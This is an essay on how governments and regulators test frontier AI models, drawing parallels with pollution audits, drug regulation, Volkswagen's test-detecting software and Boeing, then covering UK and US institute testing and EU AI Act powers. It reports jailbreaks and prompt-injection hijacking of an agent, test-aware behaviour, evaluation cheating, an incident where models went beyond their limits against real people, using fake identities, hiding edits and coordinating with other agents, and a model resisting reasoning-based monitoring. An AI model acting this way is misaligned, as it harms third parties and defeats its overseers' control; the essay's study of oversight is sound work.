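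About half of the 473 plants, chosen at random, then came under a new system. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

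Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Plants cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut most. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software to choose auditors so that officials can't influence the choice.

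The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. That matters for AI because some parts are easier to copy than others. Governments could pay AI auditors from a central fund today. Random assignment works less well with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors, since an auditor who offends one developer may lose a large share of its future work outside the scheme. Rechecks could be easier than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions changed from day to day and two honest readings could differ. A saved copy of a model stays the same, so a second tester can run the same tasks on it. The harder problem is that nobody has agreed on a standard for hacking ability equivalent to Gujarat's legal limit of 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. Without one, an auditor's pay can depend on whether a recheck reproduces its result, but not on whether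 it measured the right thing.

### Drug regulators that redo the sums

Drug regulators disagree on how much data they need. American, Japanese and Chinese regulators require companies to submit data on individual patients, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) traditionally has not, as Bhavin Busa notes in an article for PHUSE, an association for clinical data specialists. Most applicants in Europe send summaries, or patient records in PDF files that are hard to analyse, according to the EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*.

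EMA has been testing whether it should also ask companies for patient-level data. Its *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports that companies had volunteered such data in five cases by December 2023, and that 83% of the participants who answered a survey saw some added value. Regulators could answer some of their own questions without going back to the company, and the data helped most with complicated applications and drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweighed their risks. The data also helped inspectors choose which trial sites to visit. Five cases and a survey of participants are thin evidence, and nobody measured whether the decisions improved. National regulators also faced a practical obstacle because they lacked statistical programmers and knew little about the standard formats for trial data.

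An AI testing body that suddenly received a billion tokens of transcripts would probably hit the same obstacle, and it would have no standard format to learn. It would also have far less time, since a developer may release several models in the ten months the FDA normally allows itself to review a standard application for a new drug. EMA's pilot suggests running simple automatic checks on every submission and saving the full reanalysis for doubtful cases. Unlike CAISI, drug regulators can also block sales until they are satisfied, which gives companies a strong reason to send the data promptly.

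A regulator that has all the data may still not share it with the public. When an application is too incomplete to review, the FDA sends the company a letter refusing it. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, studied 103 of these letters from 2008 to 2017, which they could read because they worked at the FDA. Companies had disclosed the existence of 16 of the letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal given across all 103. The FDA itself was generally barred from disclosing a letter while the drug remained unapproved. Companies with shares traded in the US disclosed a third of their letters, while private companies disclosed 3%, which suggests that the duty to inform investors led to more disclosure than any duty to patients.

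The FDA has since begun publishing the letters it sends when it declines to approve a drug after a full review, releasing more than 200 in July 2025. It cited earlier research by its own staff, which found that companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness when they announced these decisions. In September 2025 the FDA promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. An unnamed drug company petitioned against the policy in April 2026, arguing that it exposed confidential information, and the FDA suspended publication that month. Fierce Biotech reported that the agency resumed publication in July with 14 letters and a stricter process for removing trade secrets.

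A testing body that published details of a flaw in a frontier model would face the same objection and could also help attackers, a risk that publishing a letter about a weak drug trial seldom carries. It could still publish that it had raised a concern, and how serious the concern was, without describing the flaw.

### Cars that the government buys and crashes

American car makers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and they need no approval before selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, and tests them. If a car fails, the agency can order a recall. In the late 1970s, the agency also began a programme of crashing new cars at higher speeds than the law then required and publishing the results, which now appear as star ratings. In Europe, a national authority must approve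 each type of car before it goes on sale.

Buying a test car from a dealer prevents the maker from preparing a special one. An AI testing body could do the same by opening an ordinary account under a neutral name and checking whether the model on sale performs as the system card describes. This check would have caught Meta promoting one version of its model and giving customers another, and it doesn't require the developer's agreement. Like any test of the public version, it would reveal much less about dangerous abilities.

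Crash testing also relies on a stable product. A car keeps the same frame for years, so a rating remains useful to buyers long after the test, and the tests have changed slowly enough for makers to design for them. But a developer can alter an AI model's behaviour overnight without changing its name. Recalls would also only partly work for AI, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not one that people have already downloaded.

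The road safety agency relies on reports from everyday driving as well as crash tests. After failures of Firestone tyres caused many deaths, a law passed in 2000 required car and tyre makers to send the agency regular reports of injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs. Some faults appear only after many people have driven a car in ordinary conditions, and the maker usually hears of them first. Developers are likewise the first to see how people misuse a model, so a testing body that held only evaluation data would miss part of what the developer knows.

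### Volkswagen and the car that knew it was in a laboratory

Emissions tests failed for a different reason. In the US, manufacturers measured a new engine's exhaust in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some of the tests. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

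Raw test records would not have exposed this, since the readings were genuine. The government could run the test itself, but that did not help, because the software responded to the EPA's laboratory just as it did to Volkswagen's. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both far exceeded the limit. The university published the results in 2014. Californian and federal regulators then pressed the company for an explanation for more than a year. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after they had threatened to withhold approval for the next year's cars.

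About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. By the inequality above, a penalty that large should deter almost any violation unless the chance of detection looks tiny. The people who approved the software may well have thought it was tiny, and they would not have to pay most of the penalty themselves.

The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel to a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. It shows that a government can run its own tests and still be fooled if the product can recognise the procedure. The remedies were to vary the test conditions, measure emissions in ordinary use and examine the software. AI testers have versions of all three, but the equivalent of examining the software is much harder for them. Volkswagen's engineers had written the code that detected the test, so investigators could find it and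 ask who had ordered it. Training can produce similar behaviour in a model without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing about it, in which case there is no wrongdoing for penalties to deter.

### Boeing's engineers and the regulator's signature

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve designs and test results on its behalf. The arrangement makes sense because those employees know the aircraft best, and flying became very safe while the FAA used it.

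This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In the early design, MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, but after flight tests Boeing raised this to as much as 2.5 degrees and let it act at low speeds, on the reading of a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. False sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

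The design changed after officials had assessed it, so their assessment no longer matched the aircraft. AI developers change their models much more often. The invented example earlier shows a small version of the same problem, with a two-week gap between the tested snapshot and the finished model. A testing body that relies on a developer's evaluation needs a rule for which changes require a new evaluation, and enough expertise to notice when the developer's answers are incomplete. Congress took a similar view in 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

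Delegation would be riskier in AI than it was in aviation. Aircraft engineers work to an agreed target, which is that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should be expected less than once in a billion hours of flight. Boeing's staff could misapply that standard, but they could not choose another. A developer's employees who certified a model on the government's behalf would also be deciding how safe the model had to be. After a plane crash, public investigators recover the flight recorders and usually establish the cause, but nobody has a comparable duty to find out whether a model contributed to a hacking attack.

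### Examiners who work inside the bank

American bank regulators put their own staff inside the largest banks. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work there all year. The law gives them access to the bank's books and employees, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it lets in to these resident examiners, but the evaluators work by agreement and have no legal powers.

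Examiners also check the bank's own calculations. International rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a bank that finds less risk needs less capital. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets those rules, reported that banks in several countries gave widely different answers when it asked them to assess the same imaginary set of loans. The committee later limited how far a bank's own model could reduce its capital requirement. An AI regulator could run a similar test cheaply by giving every developer the same few hundred transcripts to grade. If one developer found half as many dangerous answers as the others did, officials would know to examine its system cards more closely.

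The small number of frontier developers makes resident examiners more practical than in most industries, since a few dozen people could cover the five main American companies. The drawback is that an examiner who hopes for a job in the industry has only a few possible employers, whose pay the government can't match.

Regulators who have access to a firm's records do not always act on them either. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that examiners had identified serious weaknesses, and that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had been slow to make the bank fix the problems. Depositors could not have known about the warnings, because US rules generally forbid both the bank and its examiners to disclose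 them. The usual justification is that publishing a warning could start a run. An AI developer whose model has a known weakness does not face anything quite like a run, so that argument for secrecy is weaker in AI, though disclosing the weakness could still help attackers.

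## What have the UK and the US obtained by agreement, and what did it show?

Unlike bank examiners, AISI and CAISI staff need a developer's permission to test its models. The two bodies have tested dozens of models this way since 2023, and some of their findings had not appeared in any system card.

### What the developers agreed to

AISI started with £100 million from the British government. It was testing models by November 2023 and some unreleased ones by February 2024, according to its work log. In April 2024 Britain and the US agreed to test models together and to share research, staff and access. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. By December the two institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

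The Trump administration has since renegotiated both American agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft. AISI already worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under wider memorandums between those companies and the British government. Its research partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director.

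Testers get access to models before release, and to versions that customers can't buy. AISI can switch off the filters that watch for hacking. OpenAI let it read the raw chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, the working notes the model writes before it answers, which customers see only in summary. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

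The detailed terms are mostly secret, so outsiders must infer what the testers may publish from what they do publish. AISI usually names a model when it reports how well the model can hack, but when it reports how quickly its staff broke a model's safeguards, it usually omits the name and gives the details to the developer. Some of AISI's findings appear in developers' system cards. CAISI also published findings on named models before it stopped issuing reports in 2026.

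Members of Parliament have also had trouble getting answers. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and work. The committee's chair complained in a letter of September 7 that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

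AISI is much larger than CAISI. It had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly tests the leading models. CAISI's $10 million is roughly a ninth of AISI's budget. Even so, CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but the counts are hard to compare because one model can go through several evaluations.

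### Breaking the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The answers AISI extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

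The time the attacks took was a more useful result than their success, because developers had never claimed that their safeguards were perfect. AISI's specialists posed as attackers seeking help with biological weapons. They broke one leading model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly available method. For another model, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Many system cards report what share of a fixed list of hostile prompts a model refused. Both models can score high on that measure, because a fixed list does not adapt after a refusal as an attacker does.

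The comparison covers only two models and one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found that simple, widely known attacks still worked on other recent models, and that safeguards outside biology were often much weaker. It also checked whether more capable models resisted attacks better, and found that scores on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions mentioned earlier, explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

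The report doesn't name the model that lasted 10 minutes, though a company choosing a supplier would like to know. AISI wrote that it did not intend to compare particular models or developers. The public therefore learned that safeguards differ widely between companies, but not which companies had weak safeguards. No developer could have shown that difference by testing only its own models.

Developers learned what AISI had found in their models. Beaumont reports that AISI's joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would have left similar ones open.

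CAISI's best-documented discovery concerned ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to browse websites and use a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI had early access and continued testing after the release. Its staff found two new security flaws. When they combined these flaws with a way of feeding the agent hostile instructions, they could take control of a user's session in about half of their attempts. An attacker could then have posed as the user on any website the user had logged in to. OpenAI disclosed the flaws that September and said it had fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. OpenAI had published no figure for this risk, because it didn't know about the flaws.

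These accounts come from the developers and the testers, who all benefit from showing that the partnership works, and outsiders learn little from them about weaknesses that haven't been fixed. Still, the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were specific and serious. OpenAI was already selling the product, and nobody could have found the flaws by reading its system card more carefully.

### Confirming what Anthropic had announced

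Some government tests mainly confirmed the developer's account. The clearest case is AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when AISI published results that agreed with Anthropic's announcement within about a week of it. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

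With three successes in ten attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly defended companies whose networks an attacker has already entered. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached most of the industrial part.

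Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in three, but the newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower". AISI's April figures had probably understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were using, and the institute could correct them only because Anthropic chose to supply the newer version.

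Independent confirmation can still be useful when critics suspect a developer of exaggerating, as they did here. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, cited AISI's results as independent support for the company's claims. On April 15, a week after the announcement, two British ministers, who could rely on their own government's test, warned business leaders that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare skill (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*).

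AISI can also repeat a test across companies for years. It estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is nearly sixfold growth in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

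The estimate rests on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or longer. Leaving out any one model moves the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new results comparable, but this limit understates what recent models can do. AISI notes that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for programming tasks over a similar period. So the general trend was visible without a government laboratory, although METR measured a broader skill.

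### Chinese models that anyone can download

Neither government needed an agreement to test the leading Chinese models, because the developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CAISI and AISI can therefore run the models on their own computers, remove the safeguards and repeat the tests whenever they like.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek had not published a comparison like this. The best American model solved over 20% more of the programming and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow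 hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

CAISI has an interest in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. The commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The safety comparison also tested the models without the filters that a company selling access to them might add. But because the weights are public, a researcher who distrusts CAISI can run similar tests, which isn't possible with an unreleased American model.

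In July 2026, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, hacked about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The two institutes also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together that month and judged that it was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models.

### What happened during a routine test in July 2026

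AISI made its most alarming finding by accident. In late July, its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old hacking range with a new one. The developers' hacking filters were off, and the models had internet access so they could download tools. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

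The transcripts showed that models had taken 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations in ten runs (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a volunteer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

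Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs affected one another, which makes these rates less informative. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's model had left in public.

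AISI accepted part of the blame. Its staff had not told the models how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the model to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But in other runs Mythos 5 had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the range. AISI could not tell when the model understood that its targets were real. The institute also had a warning, because four days before the runs began it had reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

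The institute has since tightened control of internet access, begun introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and added checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also started auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR. OpenAI, which heard about the incident from AISI on August 3, said it would review how it agrees the scope and security of outside tests. A private tester, Irregular, had reported a similar accident to OpenAI on July 29, in which one of the company's models broke into a real website because a faulty setup connected the test to the internet.

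Developers had already disclosed some incidents of this kind, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. AISI's report added a case involving two companies' models, and AISI staff could search all 122 transcripts for the same behaviour. The report named both models and described AISI's own mistakes.

### Two views of GPT-6 Astra

AISI almost immediately used what it had learned to build a new test for OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra. It based the test on recent attacks by models on public software projects. The model had to solve a very hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. This time, other AI models simulated the internet, so GPT-6 Astra could not reach any real systems.

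OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released the model. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, it did so in two of 500.

The overview at the start of the card gives a different impression, with OpenAI describing Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation in which both models took the next step in more than 54,000 real coding tasks from inside the company. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. The overview doesn't mention AISI's 60 attacks, which appear much further down the card.

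| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 |
| Attacks outside the exercise, internet not mentioned | AISI | – | 60 of 499 |
| Attacks outside the exercise, internet ruled out | AISI | – | 2 of 500 |
| Obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

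AISI reported in a follow-up on September 28 that Astra carried out these simulated attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both sets of results can be right, because most of OpenAI's tasks were ordinary programming, where serious misbehaviour is rare, while AISI had deliberately put the model under pressure. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to a company that uses Astra to edit spreadsheets, and AISI's are more relevant to one that uses it to attack test networks.

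AISI pointed out a weakness in its own test. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, sometimes for correct reasons. If Astra attacked only after concluding that nobody could be hurt, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. AISI could study the question only because it had the model's raw reasoning.

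The last two rows of the table concern how easily people could supervise the model. Many monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning, so a model is harder to monitor if it can control what it writes or solve hard problems without writing anything. AISI measures the length of a maths problem by the time a person would need to solve it. Its results largely confirmed OpenAI's own finding that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the maths problems in training. It also ran out of time to test the model working as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether Astra would actually escape monitoring.

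### How AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1

British access to Anthropic's models first came into question in June 2026. On June 12 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended both models for all customers to avoid breaking the order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Four days later a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). By late July AISI was running Mythos 5 in the tests that went wrong.

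British officials had begun to plan for a longer loss of access. The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent study of what would happen if Britain lost access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language account, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, all of them American. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked Anthropic to do so. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the US had the model, and Bloomberg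 reported that the company gave the institute no reason for withholding it. OpenAI, by contrast, had given AISI early access to Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1.

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with its partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The official's claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless the US had already finished its own review of Astra.

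AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had lost access to Mythos 5.1. Mint reported that he also stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything else.

On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. He gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers had spoken to technology executives. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not list every model under test, so it was unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology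 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What consent is worth

The interruption lasted about six weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and diplomacy seems to have ended it. By October, American companies had been using the model for a month and a half, so it was too late for a pre-deployment test. An ordinary Fable 5.1 account would have been a poor substitute because of that model's safeguards.

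The US government asked the companies to wait, and a developer that had received an export order in June had good reason to agree. So a British agreement with an American developer holds only as long as the American government tolerates it. There is no public evidence that a developer shut testers out here because it disliked their findings, which is the usual worry about voluntary access.

CAISI's agreements are voluntary too, but its access is more secure than AISI's because it belongs to the department that issued the June order. A developer that refused to cooperate would have to consider what else the department might do, so developers' consent is less free than the word "voluntary" suggests.

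A British law requiring tests might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because it would apply most easily to models sold in Britain and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. But Britain could have required a test of the underlying model before Fable 5.1 could be sold there. Anthropic might then have had to choose between serving British customers and complying with the White House's request.

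Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill might also be cautious about embarrassing it. AISI's habit of leaving out names when it describes weak safeguards is consistent with this, although it also keeps attackers from learning which model to try first. But in August AISI named the two models that had misbehaved in its tests, and on September 28 it published its critical follow-up on Astra while its access to new models was in doubt.

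Governments have also obtained unusually deep access by agreement. Developers switched off filters, supplied unfinished versions of models and, in OpenAI's case, let British officials see a model's raw reasoning. Developers had a reason to cooperate, because AISI and CAISI found flaws that the companies could fix.

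## What can governments demand by law?

Developers can legally refuse to give AISI or CAISI access to their models, but if they refuse the European Commission, it can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). American law requires much less. California and New York require developers to report some information, but neither state can require them to let it test a model.

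The strictest EU duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as a biological attack or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and frontier models are well above that threshold.

### From paperwork to a test

The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, lets it request the technical documentation developers must keep, which includes their evaluation results. It can also request any further information it needs to assess compliance, and it doesn't have to suspect a breach first. In each request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline and state the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer.

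For the invented developer with 40 hacking puzzles, the documentation would contain the 58% score and a description of the test. The 400 transcripts would probably count as further information, so the Commission would have to explain why it needed them. That shouldn't be hard, because developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them to a high standard, and the score alone doesn't show whether they did.

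The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under *Article 92* of the European Commission's text, either because the information it obtained under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It need not ask for documents first when investigating a systemic risk. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the board has no veto.

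The Act provides for such an investigation particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The European Commission appoints the panel's 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets them send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk. An alert needs a majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so at least 31 must agree. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control.

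Under *Article 101* of the European Commission's text, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or denies access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a maximum of only 1% for withholding information or access, but the current text applies the 3% maximum to all these offences. Lawfare calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

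For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine of 3% of the previous year's turnover would be €1.2 billion, roughly a thousand times the most that California's SB-53 allows for one violation. A refusal is also much easier to detect than a false score, because the Commission knows when an answer hasn't arrived. AI companies' rapid growth weakens the deterrent somewhat. If a developer's turnover triples in a year, 3% of last year's turnover is 1% of this year's.

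### As much access as an employee has

Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model, or by other technical means, "including source code". That left developers and officials to argue about how deep the access could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, largely settles this. The Commission may ask for the model's weights and for access to the computers that host it, and may inspect and change the running model's state. It can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

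The developer must not impose limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The regulation doesn't mention a helpful-only version of the model, but safeguards that blocked the testers' questions would probably count as such limits. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the tests, as far as needed to keep them confidential. AISI, by contrast, has to ask developers to do this.

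The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have them, so a strict ban would have left few candidates. The Commission can appoint experts directly from the scientific panel, which includes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but it can't veto the Commission's choice or choose the expert itself, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

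Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, however, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening proceedings.

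The public gains much less from these rules than the Commission does. Once proceedings are open, the Commission must keep business secrets confidential. A developer may have to justify each secret it claims, and the Commission can set the claim aside if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. But neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings.

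### Five transcripts from each test

Some evaluation data reaches the AI Office without a request. Developers can show compliance with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show compliance another way.

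Signatories of the safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on its risks. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, describes its evaluations and their results, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version on time. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced, and more if the AI Office asks.

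Few governments are legally entitled to any transcripts, but five are often too few to reveal a problem. In the invented example, the model looked up the answer in 12 of its 400 attempts. Five random transcripts have about a 14% chance of including at least one of those 12, and about a 41% chance of including at least one of the 40 refusals. The AI Office would need about 88 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a looked-up answer. It can ask for that many, but after reading the first five it will often see no reason to. It also relies on the developer to choose the transcripts at random.

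Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days to make a first report on a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

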